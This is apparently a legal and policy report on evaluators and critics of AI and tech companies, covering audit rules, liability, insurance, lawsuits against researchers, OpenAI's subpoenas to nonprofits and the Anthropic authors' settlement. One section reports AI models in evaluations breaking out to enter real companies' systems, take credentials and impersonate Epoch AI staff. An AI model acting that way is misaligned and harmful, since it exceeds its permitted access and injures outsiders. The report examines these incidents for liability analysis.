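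Both papers use financial auditing as a model. Before an American accounting firm accepts a listed company as a client, and every year afterward, it must describe in writing any relationship that might reasonably affect its independence. The partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years. A firm generally cannot audit a company if someone in a senior financial post there worked on the firm's audit team for that company within the previous year. Charnock and colleagues propose similar disclosure, rotation and waiting periods for AI evaluators, but warn that few people have the necessary skills and that strict rules could exclude too many of them.

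Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms of engagement, so that developers cannot shop for the most lenient auditor. These terms would also save small evaluators some of the cost of negotiating. A nonprofit would oversee the auditors and could revoke the accreditation of any that did poor work. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines American accounting firms. The power to revoke accreditation would make a friendly report less valuable to a developer, but it would not give an honest auditor any claim against a developer that withheld documents.

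Financial auditing has not solved the payment problem, since companies pay the accountants who audit them. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. But a listed company must have an auditor, and if it dismisses one, it has to announce the change publicly and disclose recent disagreements over the accounts. An AI developer in a voluntary program can leave without announcing it.

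Charnock and colleagues would let developers redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and keep control of its wording. If the developer ignored a serious finding, evaluators could take it to the board or a similar body, and eventually to the government. A letter to the board costs an evaluator less than a lawsuit, though the board may have the same reasons as the managers to do nothing. The paper also considers an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings but not hide that the assessment took place. Such a clause might persuade more developers to take part, but the paper recommends a guarantee that developers cannot block publication.

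Both papers support a safe harbor for auditors. In Charnock and colleagues' version, the developer promises in the contract not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. This version is easier to apply than a safe harbor for uninvited testers because the two sides can list the permitted tests beforehand. But anyone who did not sign the contract can still sue the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want governments as well as developers to create safe harbors, provided auditors follow established best practices and the protection does not create a "liability gap", in which an injured person has nobody to sue.

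### When a test harms an outsider

Two incidents in 2026 showed how an evaluator could end up owing money to someone it had never heard of. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and entered the systems of three real organizations. The tests ran in an environment built by Irregular, a firm that assesses models' hacking abilities for frontier developers. According to a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006. In four of them, the fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data.

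Both companies contributed to the accident. Irregular chose the name, and a misconfiguration left its machines connected to the internet. Anthropic supplied the models without the safeguards it uses in its public products, and says those safeguards would have blocked the behavior. Anthropic says neither company knew about the connection at the time.

The victims had no contract with either company, so their most obvious claim would be negligence. They would have to show that a company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused their loss. Some states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. A claim under the CFAA would be harder because it requires intentional access, and neither company meant its model to enter a real system. Courts have not settled how an AI agent's apparent intentions affect such a claim.

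Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* contains facts that could help either side in court. Irregular normally checks that an invented name does not belong to a real company, but this time its check missed the domain, which a victim could present as carelessness. Irregular usually has to finish these evaluations in 48 to 72 hours, which might shift some of the blame to the developers if they set the deadlines. It also writes that the target lacked several common security practices, and courts in most states reduce damages if the victim was careless too.

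A victim would first have to learn what had happened. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the affected organizations did not detect the activity themselves, and that the companies responsible for the tests held the main evidence. At least some victims found out only when notified, months after the earliest intrusion. The firm advises companies to ask for contractual notice of accidents that start in a supplier's testing environment. Someone who is not a party to the contract has no such right and might need discovery to obtain the logs.

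One mistake by an evaluator can also affect several clients. Irregular says the same scenario involved more than one of its customers, and Cai and Satter (2026) reported for Reuters that OpenAI also disclosed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular waited for its customers to comment publicly before publishing its own account, which does not mention compensation or who would pay it.

EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) advises organizations that buy AI models to ask how the contracts divide responsibility for such accidents. To see why, suppose a test causes $3 million of damage to an outsider, the evaluator's fee was $200,000, and a court would hold either company liable for the whole loss:

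| Contract between evaluator and developer | If the outsider collects from the developer | If the outsider collects from the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | The developer pays and may seek a contribution from the evaluator | The evaluator pays and may seek a contribution from the developer |
| The developer indemnifies the evaluator | The developer bears the loss | The developer repays the evaluator |
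| The evaluator indemnifies the developer | The evaluator repays the developer $3 million | The evaluator bears the loss |
| The evaluator indemnifies the developer, up to its fee | The evaluator repays the developer $200,000 | The evaluator bears the loss |

The cap in the last row limits what the evaluator owes the developer, but not what an outsider can claim from the evaluator. An injured company would probably pursue the developer first because the developer has more money. That protects the evaluator only if the contract does not let the developer recover what it pays from the evaluator. An indemnity from a frontier developer is worth much more than one from a small testing firm, which might go bankrupt before paying.

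The second incident, in October 2026, caused less damage. AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, and impersonated its staff, but they accessed no private data. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* traces the three events to an alignment evaluation involving Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company.

Epoch would have little to gain from suing on these facts. It could claim the cost of the staff time it spent investigating, but lawyers could easily cost more. Trajectory Labs is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, but this status does not protect it from a negligence claim. If the agents had deceived someone into sending money or had disabled the site, the claim could have exceeded what a small evaluator can pay.

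### Insurance

No insurer is publicly known to sell a policy designed for AI evaluators, and the price and terms of any cover evaluators have are unconfirmed. Conventional security testers can buy cyber insurance and professional liability insurance, which covers claims of careless work. Such a policy might cover a misconfigured test, depending on its terms for harm caused by an AI agent.

Insurers have been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly, and to require the frontier developers they buy from to carry explicit AI cover. The second measure could also help evaluators, because an insured developer is better able to keep a promise to indemnify them.

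An evaluator would also have to compare its insurance policy with its audit contract, because liability policies often exclude obligations that the policyholder accepted only by contract. If an evaluator promised to cover all of a developer's losses, its insurer might pay for those caused by the evaluator's own carelessness but refuse to pay for the rest.

### Laws that require an outside audit

Much outside auditing of frontier models still rests on promises. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving evaluators employee-like access, and companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors, who include METR and Apollo Research, but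 argued that the terms fell short of what OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged. An evaluator could enforce its own agreement with OpenAI, but it would have trouble suing over anything Altman promised publicly that the agreement leaves out.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to hire any. Illinois's SB 315 goes further. As quoted by Charnock and colleagues, it requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent ...". This should give auditors some bargaining power, since a developer that drives one away has to find another. But the duty falls on the developer, which chooses whom to hire. It is unconfirmed whether the act also gives the auditor a right to particular documents, or a right to sue for them.

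The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in certain circumstances. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission enforces the act and can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission can demand access for those experts and impose fines, but an evaluator hired by the developer can enforce only its contract.

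The EU's Digital Services Act offers auditors more support, although it covers very large online platforms and search engines rather than AI models as such. The companies that run these services must pay for an independent audit every year, give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and answer their questions. The fee must not depend on the result. The Commission, not the auditor, punishes violations. But an auditor that cannot examine something must explain why in its report, which the company must send to the Commission and later publish.

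## What happens when a technology company takes legal action against its critics?

Auditors can negotiate with a developer before they start work, but critics usually have no agreement with the company they criticize and may first hear from its lawyers after they publish something. The company can sue critics directly. If it is already in a lawsuit with someone else, it can also subpoena critics, which forces them to respond to its demands even though it hasn't accused them of anything.

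The best evidence on direct suits comes from suits over social media research, since no comparable suit against an AI evaluator is publicly known. The main cases involve X, formerly Twitter. The AI company xAI, which develops Grok, bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. X and xAI also sue together, as in *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al* (2026), a federal case in Texas against Apple and OpenAI.

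### X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that studies harmful posts on social networks. In February 2023, it estimated that ten accounts Elon Musk had let back onto Twitter would earn the company up to $19 million a year from advertising. Its researchers had collected 9,615 public posts from those accounts with a free tool that works through Twitter's search function. For other publications, they used Brandwatch, a service that analyzes posts for paying customers. According to X, as Twitter is now called, CCDH was not a Brandwatch customer and used a login borrowed from the European Climate Foundation, which was.

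X sued in July 2023. It claimed that scraping the posts, or collecting them automatically, broke the terms of service CCDH had accepted when it opened an account in 2019. It also claimed that CCDH had violated the CFAA by using the borrowed login, and had interfered with Brandwatch's contract with X and caused Brandwatch to break it. X said at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing CCDH's work, and estimated its losses at tens of millions of dollars. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required proving that CCDH had published something false.

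In March 2024, Charles Breyer, a federal judge in San Francisco, threw out X Corp's entire suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (Breyer, 2024).

The contract claim failed because of the damages X sought. X had lost money because advertisers read CCDH's reports, and it would have lost nothing if CCDH had collected the same posts without publishing anything. Breyer held that X could not use a contract claim to recover damages for publication. He added that nobody opening a Twitter account in 2019 could have foreseen that copying some public posts would cost the company millions after a new owner changed its policies. X asked to amend its complaint to claim the cost of its staff's response, which it put at dozens of hours or more. Breyer refused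 because he did not believe that a search of ten users' posts required such a response, and he suspected X of trying to make CCDH spend more on its defense.

Using someone else's login usually strengthens a hacking claim, but X's claim failed because it did not meet the $5,000 loss threshold. X's complaint described the cost of an internal investigation, but Breyer, following *Van Buren*, counted only technological harm, and CCDH had not corrupted or deleted anything. Because this weakness was visible in the complaint, CCDH did not have to go through discovery to prove it.

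In *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech* (2024), the law professor Eric Goldman welcomed the result but doubted some of the reasoning. He thought Breyer had made too much of what CCDH could foresee, since people stay bound by a contract when circumstances change. He thought the real problem was tracing the lost advertising back to the scraping, and suspected another judge might decide differently on other facts.

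His doubts matter for AI evaluators. A developer can make a loss easier to foresee by mentioning it in its terms, as Anthropic does with "reputational harms". An evaluator who recently accepted those terms would struggle to use CCDH's argument about 2019. The argument that a company cannot recover publication damages through a contract claim would help more, because it does not depend on when the user signed up.

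X appealed. MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers* quotes X's lawyers calling this "a garden-variety contract- and tort-law case" that Breyer had turned into one about free speech. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the Ninth Circuit judges who heard the appeal seemed skeptical. One questioned the contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. No ruling is publicly known as of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after CCDH won.

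### How the anti-SLAPP motion worked

CCDH got rid of three of the four claims with California's anti-SLAPP law. SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", a suit that aims to silence someone by making them pay for a defense. The defendant files a special motion early in the case, and the judge takes two steps:

1. The defendant has to show that the claim arises from speech, or from conduct that furthers speech, on a public issue. CCDH's reports qualified, and so did its data collection, which Breyer treated as newsgathering even if the methods were improper.
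2. The plaintiff then has to show that it will probably win. If it can't, the judge strikes the claim and the plaintiff must pay the defendant's legal fees for the motion.

Fee awards for successful anti-SLAPP motions lower a defendant's expected costs. In a hypothetical case, a researcher would need $400,000 to defeat a baseless suit, and an anti-SLAPP motion would cost $60,000 and have a 75% chance of success. If the motion succeeds, the company pays the $60,000. If it fails, the researcher has spent $60,000 and still faces the $400,000. The researcher's expected cost is 25% of $460,000, or $115,000. With a cheaper defense, the researcher can refuse more of the company's demands. The prospect of a fee award may also persuade a lawyer to represent a defendant who cannot pay.

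The law has gaps that a company with good lawyers can use. It does not apply to federal claims, so Breyer had to dismiss the CFAA claim under the ordinary rules, which do not shift fees. In federal court, the motion is also much less useful when the parties dispute the facts. A judge in the Ninth Circuit can decide it on the complaint alone if the defendant argues that the claim is legally inadequate, but if the defendant disputes the evidence, the plaintiff must be allowed discovery first.

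In October 2025, the Ninth Circuit decided in *Gopher Media v. Melone* that defendants can no longer appeal immediately when a federal judge denies an anti-SLAPP motion, according to Haynes Boone's *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Right of Immediate Appeal* (2025). They may have to pay for discovery and a trial before a higher court can rule that the suit should have ended at the start.

### Media Matters and the choice of court

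Media Matters for America, a liberal nonprofit that monitors the press, fared much worse than CCDH. In November 2023, it reported that X was showing major companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. X sued within days, accusing the group of manipulating the platform to produce those pairings. X claimed that Media Matters had interfered with its contracts and business relationships and disparaged its business.

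X filed the suit in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, although X was then based in San Francisco and Media Matters in Washington. Texas has an anti-SLAPP law, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, ruled in 2019 that the law does not apply in federal court. Media Matters therefore could not use it to seek early dismissal and recover its legal fees. Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case in August 2024. Fortune (2024) reported complaints that Musk was seeking a sympathetic judge. It also reported that legal costs had already led Media Matters to lay off staff.

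X also sued Media Matters in Ireland in December 2023, its Singapore affiliate filed another case in July 2024, and its British subsidiary threatened a defamation claim (Michigan Public, 2025). Each country required separate lawyers. In March 2025, Media Matters sued X in California, arguing that X's terms of service required it to bring such disputes in San Francisco. A judge there ordered X to stop pursuing the Irish case, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). The same rule on delay applies to every party, even though a defendant paying for several cases can easily be late with one of them.

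Media Matters' legal bills reached about $15 million in 20 months, or about $750,000 a month, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Top Liberal Group Falls Into Crisis* (2025). X's suits account for only part of that total, which also includes the cost of responding to government investigations. The Advocate, drawing on the same reporting, reports that Media Matters lost major donors and considered closing. Settlement talks failed after Musk's side demanded a full retraction, the group's assets and its dissolution.

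Discovery also put Media Matters' funding at risk. O'Connor ordered it to give X information about its donors, who might stop giving if Musk knew their names. The Fifth Circuit suspended that order in *X Corp. v. Media Matters for America* (2024). 600 Camp's *X on discovery requests about donors* (2024) explains that the judges were concerned about how broad the requests were and the risk that donors would face harassment. The court later heard argument on the order itself, but the result is unconfirmed. Brewer (2026) reported in *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* that O'Connor's court ordered Media Matters in April 2026 to hand over employee lists and information about its editorial process.

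Media Matters can demand documents from X too. The two sides were still arguing over documents in July 2026, nearly three years after X sued. That month, the court ordered X to produce formerly public posts that X had deleted, but not those that users had deleted themselves, according to Mealey's *Motions To Compel Partially Granted In X Corp. Ad Dispute* (2026). The posts X must produce might help Media Matters show that its report was accurate.

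Some defendants shut down before a judge has ruled on anything. In August 2024, X sued the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, a small nonprofit project of the World Federation of Advertisers, and accused its members of illegally boycotting the platform. The federation closed the project within days and said that the allegations had drained its resources.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Facebook removed the researchers Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy from its platform without filing a suit. They ran New York University's Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising. Thousands of volunteers installed its browser extension, which copied the ads Facebook showed them and the company's explanation of why they saw each one.

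In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook sent the researchers a letter demanding that they shut down the project and delete their data, because Facebook's terms banned automated data collection. They refused. In August 2021, Facebook closed their accounts and cut off their access to its archive of political ads, which they also used for other research.

Facebook said it had closed the researchers' accounts to protect users' privacy, as its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required. Two days later, Samuel Levine, who ran the commission's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. The letter removed Facebook's best public justification but did not require it to reopen the accounts. An AI developer could close an evaluator's accounts in the same way. The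 evaluator would then have even less access than the Facebook researchers did, because volunteers cannot easily supply a model's answers to new adversarial tests.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 over its shift from a charity toward a for-profit business. OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment. During discovery in 2025, it subpoenaed nonprofits that had opposed the same restructuring, to find out whether Musk or another competitor was backing the groups.

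At least seven nonprofits have said they received a subpoena from OpenAI, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) in The Verge. They were Encode, the Future of Life Institute, The Midas Project, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the San Francisco Foundation and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. OpenAI also served some of their leaders personally.

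Encode had three full-time employees and had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety bill. A sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, while he was having dinner with his wife. OpenAI later published the nine requests, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reprints in full:

| Request | What OpenAI demanded | Connection to Musk's suit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | Documents on any role Musk had in founding or funding Encode | Direct |
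| 2, 3 | Documents on Encode's dealings with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute over OpenAI or the suit | Direct for Musk, weaker for the others |
| 5 | The name of every funder, with amounts and dates | Only if a funder was acting for Musk |
| 6 | All documents about OpenAI's governance and any change to it | Related to the subject of the suit, but not limited to Musk |
| 7 | All documents about SB 53 or its effect on OpenAI, including any coordination with Musk | None, except for the part about Musk |
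| 8 | Documents on any role Musk had in an open letter to OpenAI | Direct |
| 9 | Documents on the February 2025 bid to buy OpenAI, or any other bid | Direct |

Calvin said Encode had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, so several requests were easy to answer. Requests 6 and 7 were harder because they covered private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI sent the requests while the legislature was debating SB 53, and Calvin kept quiet about them until the governor had signed the bill.

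In August 2025, OpenAI sent 15-page subpoenas to The Midas Project and to Tyler Johnston, its founder and only employee. The organization had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. OpenAI asked for all their funding sources and everything they had about the company's restructuring. The Midas Project had helped publish a long report on OpenAI that relied partly on confidential conversations with former employees, so full compliance would have exposed those sources to OpenAI.

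Other recipients had similar complaints. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Verge that her organization had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and said it had no relationship with Musk. She called the subpoena a "fishing expedition" into the foundation's strategy. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly had to answer requests about two other California bills, one of which the governor had vetoed the year before.

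Johnston said the subpoenas also kept him from getting legal insurance. Every insurer he approached afterwards turned him down, he said, and at least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as its reason. No insurer has publicly confirmed this. Without insurance, The Midas Project would have to pay for its own defense if anyone sued it.

### OpenAI's explanation and the reply

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas in October 2025 as a routine step in a lawsuit in which, he said, Musk was trying to damage the company for his own benefit. Encode had supported part of Musk's case in a brief filed as an amicus, an outsider who advises the court, and Kwon thought it reasonable to ask who was paying for that. The other groups had campaigned against the restructuring and could also have had Musk's backing. Kwon also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB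 53, and that lawyers routinely start by requesting "all" documents and then negotiate the request down.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, disagreed. He wrote that filing an amicus brief does not make an organization a party to the case, and that companies very rarely subpoena nonprofits for doing so. Encode's brief had already disclosed its funding for that work. Page also noted that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, The Midas Project and Ekō had not filed briefs in Musk's case. All three had criticized both the restructuring and Musk. Page had worked with several of these groups on an open letter, so he was not neutral. But he accepted that OpenAI was entitled to evidence about Musk's alleged harassment if it asked narrow questions.

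Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, publicly criticized the company while working there. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Achiam believed that Musk was "certainly out to get us" and that OpenAI could legitimately join debates on regulation. But he worried that the company would lose the public's trust if it even seemed to be targeting small opponents.

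In August 2025, a judge who had let OpenAI seek discovery about Musk's attempts to acquire the company said the court was reconsidering, after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening". That remark concerned discovery in the case generally. It is unconfirmed whether any judge ruled on what Encode or The Midas Project had to produce.

OpenAI's subpoenas seem to have produced little. Calvin said that Encode sent a written objection to handing over its private communications and that OpenAI never replied. Kwon similarly said that Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, that discovery had closed, and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. Johnston also avoided handing over everything OpenAI had asked for.

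Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, with more than $100 billion at stake, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026). The trial was about Musk's claims against OpenAI, not the subpoenas, and its final outcome is unconfirmed. In May 2026, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs in several copyright suits against it the deposition transcripts of Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella from Musk's case, MLex (2026) reported.

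### How to resist a subpoena, and what it costs

A person who ignores a federal subpoena can be held in contempt of court. But a subpoena for documents is a demand signed by a lawyer, usually before any judge has reviewed it, and the recipient can respond in several ways.

The cheapest response to a subpoena is a written objection, which the recipient normally has to send within 14 days. It suspends the duty to produce the documents. If the company still wants them, it has to ask a court, usually one near the recipient, to enforce the subpoena. For Johnston, that would have been a court in Oklahoma. Many disputes end at this stage or in negotiation over a narrower request, as Kwon said.

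The recipient can instead ask a judge to quash the subpoena (cancel it) or to limit it with a protective order. This gives more certainty but requires a full legal argument. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Verge that fighting OpenAI in this way would be as expensive as searching the records and complying. The table uses invented hours and $525 an hour, the average rate in AIPLA's survey:

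| Response | Lawyers' hours | Cost | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written objection | 10 | $5,250 | The company gives up, negotiates or goes to court |
| Objection and negotiation | 30 | $15,750 | The recipient produces a smaller set of documents |
| Motion to quash | 100 | $52,500 | A judge decides |
| Full compliance | 100 | $52,500, plus staff time | The company gets the documents |

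Either of the last two would have taken at least 70% of a year's income for The Midas Project. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Sending another subpoena cost OpenAI very little by comparison, since it could reuse much of the text.

Advocacy groups have an additional defense. When it supported Media Matters, the Knight First Amendment Institute explained that several federal appeals courts recognize a First Amendment privilege for information about an organization's supporters and private associations. A company can overcome this privilege by showing a strong enough need for the information. OpenAI would have had trouble showing why it needed every funder's name when it could have asked only about Musk.

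Claiming the privilege properly also costs money. O'Connor found that Media Matters had waived it by not raising it correctly. The appeals judges who suspended the donor order were puzzled that Media Matters had not at least searched for the documents and listed the ones it wanted to withhold, according to an extract published by Reason. A group with one employee may struggle to list thousands of messages one by one to keep them secret.

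Federal rules offer outsiders some protection from the cost of responding to a subpoena. The lawyer who issues it must take reasonable steps to avoid imposing an undue burden, and courts can penalize lawyers who don't. A judge who orders an outsider to comply over its objection must protect it from significant costs. In *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that $20,000 was significant for a nonprofit advocacy group, so the party demanding the documents had to pay enough of the cost to make the rest insignificant. But a group gets this protection only if the dispute reaches a judge. A group that complies without objecting, or pays a lawyer to negotiate, usually gets nothing back. Grimmelmann said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

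Anti-SLAPP laws do little to help these groups. California's law lets a defendant ask a court to strike a "cause of action", and a subpoena is not one because it makes no legal claim against the recipient. Encode was not a defendant, so it had no claim to strike and could not win fees as CCDH did. Goldman wants Congress to pass a federal anti-SLAPP law, which could cover CFAA claims and suits in Texas but would not cover subpoenas unless Congress included them.

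### Motive and effect

Breyer's ruling is the clearest finding that a technology company sued to punish its critics. He inferred this purpose from X's complaint, which discussed CCDH's publications at length even though the legal claims were about data. He had not heard testimony from anyone at X about the decision to sue, and X disputes his conclusion.

The evidence about Media Matters is less direct. A demand that it dissolve suggests that X wanted more than compensation, although parties often start settlement talks with extreme demands. A D.C. Circuit (2025) order recounts that federal courts found Texas's and Missouri's investigations of Media Matters were probably retaliation for its speech. Those findings concern state officials, so they do not prove X's motive.

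No court is known to have found that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. The best evidence of such intent is its requests about legislation, which had so little to do with Musk. There is also evidence that the company sincerely suspected a plot. On a call with nonprofits that opposed its restructuring, an OpenAI representative suggested that competitors were funding them, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*. The company also sent requests to Jeffrey Gardner, a test-preparation teacher in New York whose home belonged to a company called Tesla Place. Gardner said the name came from a street he used to live on. OpenAI had more reason to suspect the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk had given $10 million in 2015.

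Timothy Lee, a journalist, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this in 20 years of covering such cases. He suggested a third explanation, that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon defended the requests, so this is less convincing as an excuse, but it could still explain why they were so broad.

Whichever explanation is right, the recipients had to find lawyers, but OpenAI's subpoenas did not silence the groups that spoke publicly about them. Encode kept working on SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and both Encode and The Midas Project drew far more attention to their criticism by publicizing the demands. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October. The groups that went public are the ones least likely to have been frightened, so their experience doesn't show how many others dropped a report or turned down a source because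 they could not afford a lawyer.

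## What did the authors' class action against Anthropic achieve?

An author whose book a developer copied can seek damages, unlike a nonprofit that receives a subpoena, and some lawyers will take the author's case for a share of the award. In August 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in San Francisco on behalf of themselves and other copyright owners. They had written nine of the books that Anthropic copied. In July 2026, a judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement, which Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes as the largest known in a US copyright case.

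### Training and piracy

Many of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) come from Anthropic's own documents. In early 2021, cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Chief executive Dario Amodei had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully. In 2024 the company switched to buying printed books, many of them used, and scanning the pages after cutting off the bindings. It spent many millions of dollars on the books.

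Anthropic asked for an early ruling on fair use, the rule that allows some copying of protected works without permission. Judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", meaning that its purpose was very different from that of the books. He ruled that scanning purchased books was also fair use, since each digital copy replaced a paper one. But he found that Anthropic had no right to fill a permanent library with pirated copies, and he ordered a trial on those copies and the resulting damages.

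Fair use is a defense, so Anthropic had to prove it. The company resisted disclosing which copies it had used for training and took back a spreadsheet on the subject that it had already given the authors. Alsup held the gaps in the evidence against Anthropic. Placing the burden of proof on the defendant helps a plaintiff who cannot afford to fight over every missing document.

### From three authors to a class

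Anthropic argued that a class action would be a nightmare because someone would have to identify millions of books and their owners. Alsup pointed out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) that Anthropic had already done much of this work. It had downloaded catalogs listing titles, authors and ISBNs (standard book identifiers), and used such data to find duplicates and choose books to buy.

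The class Alsup certified in July 2025 covered copyright owners of books Anthropic had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, whether or not it had used the books for training, according to MLex's *US judge certifies 'pirated books' class of copyright owners suing Anthropic* (2025). Alsup left out Books3 because its files were less complete and harder to identify, the law firm Benesch explains, and he refused to certify a class for the scanned books. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) objected that he had glossed over how hard it can be to determine who owns a book's copyright.

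Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class ruling immediately. The two sides signed a preliminary deal less than seven weeks after Alsup's ruling, before the court had decided whether to grant the review.

The possible damages explain the hurry. The table multiplies the statutory amounts by the 482,460 works in the settlement:

| Outcome | Per work | All 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for innocent infringement | $200 | $96 million |
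| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement, before fees and costs | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for willful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

A novelist suing alone over one pirated book would have posed little threat to Anthropic. The most common award in copyright cases is $750, according to Alsup, and even $30,000 would not cover the usual cost of a trial. The class lawyers valued their time at $27.1 million, including work still to come, and had spent $2.6 million on expenses. Together, those sums come to about $62 for each covered work, so even the ordinary minimum award of $750 per work would have covered the cost of the case about 12 times over.

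Anthropic settled for about 2% of the maximum statutory damages for willful infringement. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, rejected complaints that this was too little. She wrote in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the class could have lost at trial and received nothing. A multibillion-dollar verdict would also have carried risk, because courts have warned that huge statutory awards to a class may violate the defendant's right to due process.

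### Fees, payments and appeals

The class lawyers first asked for $300 million, then reduced their request to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101.6 million, which is 6.8% of the fund and 3.75 times the value of their time at their usual rates. The multiplier is partly a reward for the risk that they would not be paid for their work, which had reached about 22,500 hours by December 2025. The cut from $187.5 million left the class about $195 more for each claimed work. The three lead plaintiffs had reviewed filings, testified in depositions and traveled to several hearings. They each requested $50,000 and received $15,000.

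Owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91%, by April 2026. After fees and costs, the settlement leaves about $3,127 per claimed work, according to a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). For most books still under contract, the author and publisher each get half by default. The author's half, $1,564, would pay for about three hours of a lawyer's time at the average rate. Authors who have recovered their rights keep the whole amount.

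Many authors dislike the even split. It also sends a large part of the money to companies, some of which could have sued on their own. The British publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles in the settlement. At half of $3,127 each, it would eventually receive about $22 million.

Payments began in late November 2026. The first installment was $2,203.56 per work and covered books whose owners agreed on how to divide the money (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*). EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026) confirms that Bloomsbury has received about $9.3 million. That would cover roughly 8,400 titles at the default split, so many of Bloomsbury's titles may still be unpaid or have a different split. Anthropic's last $450 million is due by September 25, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement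 2026*.

Even a small dispute can delay an author's money. In *Anthropic Settlement*, Powers (2026) complained that the administrator still listed seven of her works as disputed after she and her publisher had agreed. A neutral lawyer appointed by the court settles any remaining disagreements, and no one can appeal those decisions.

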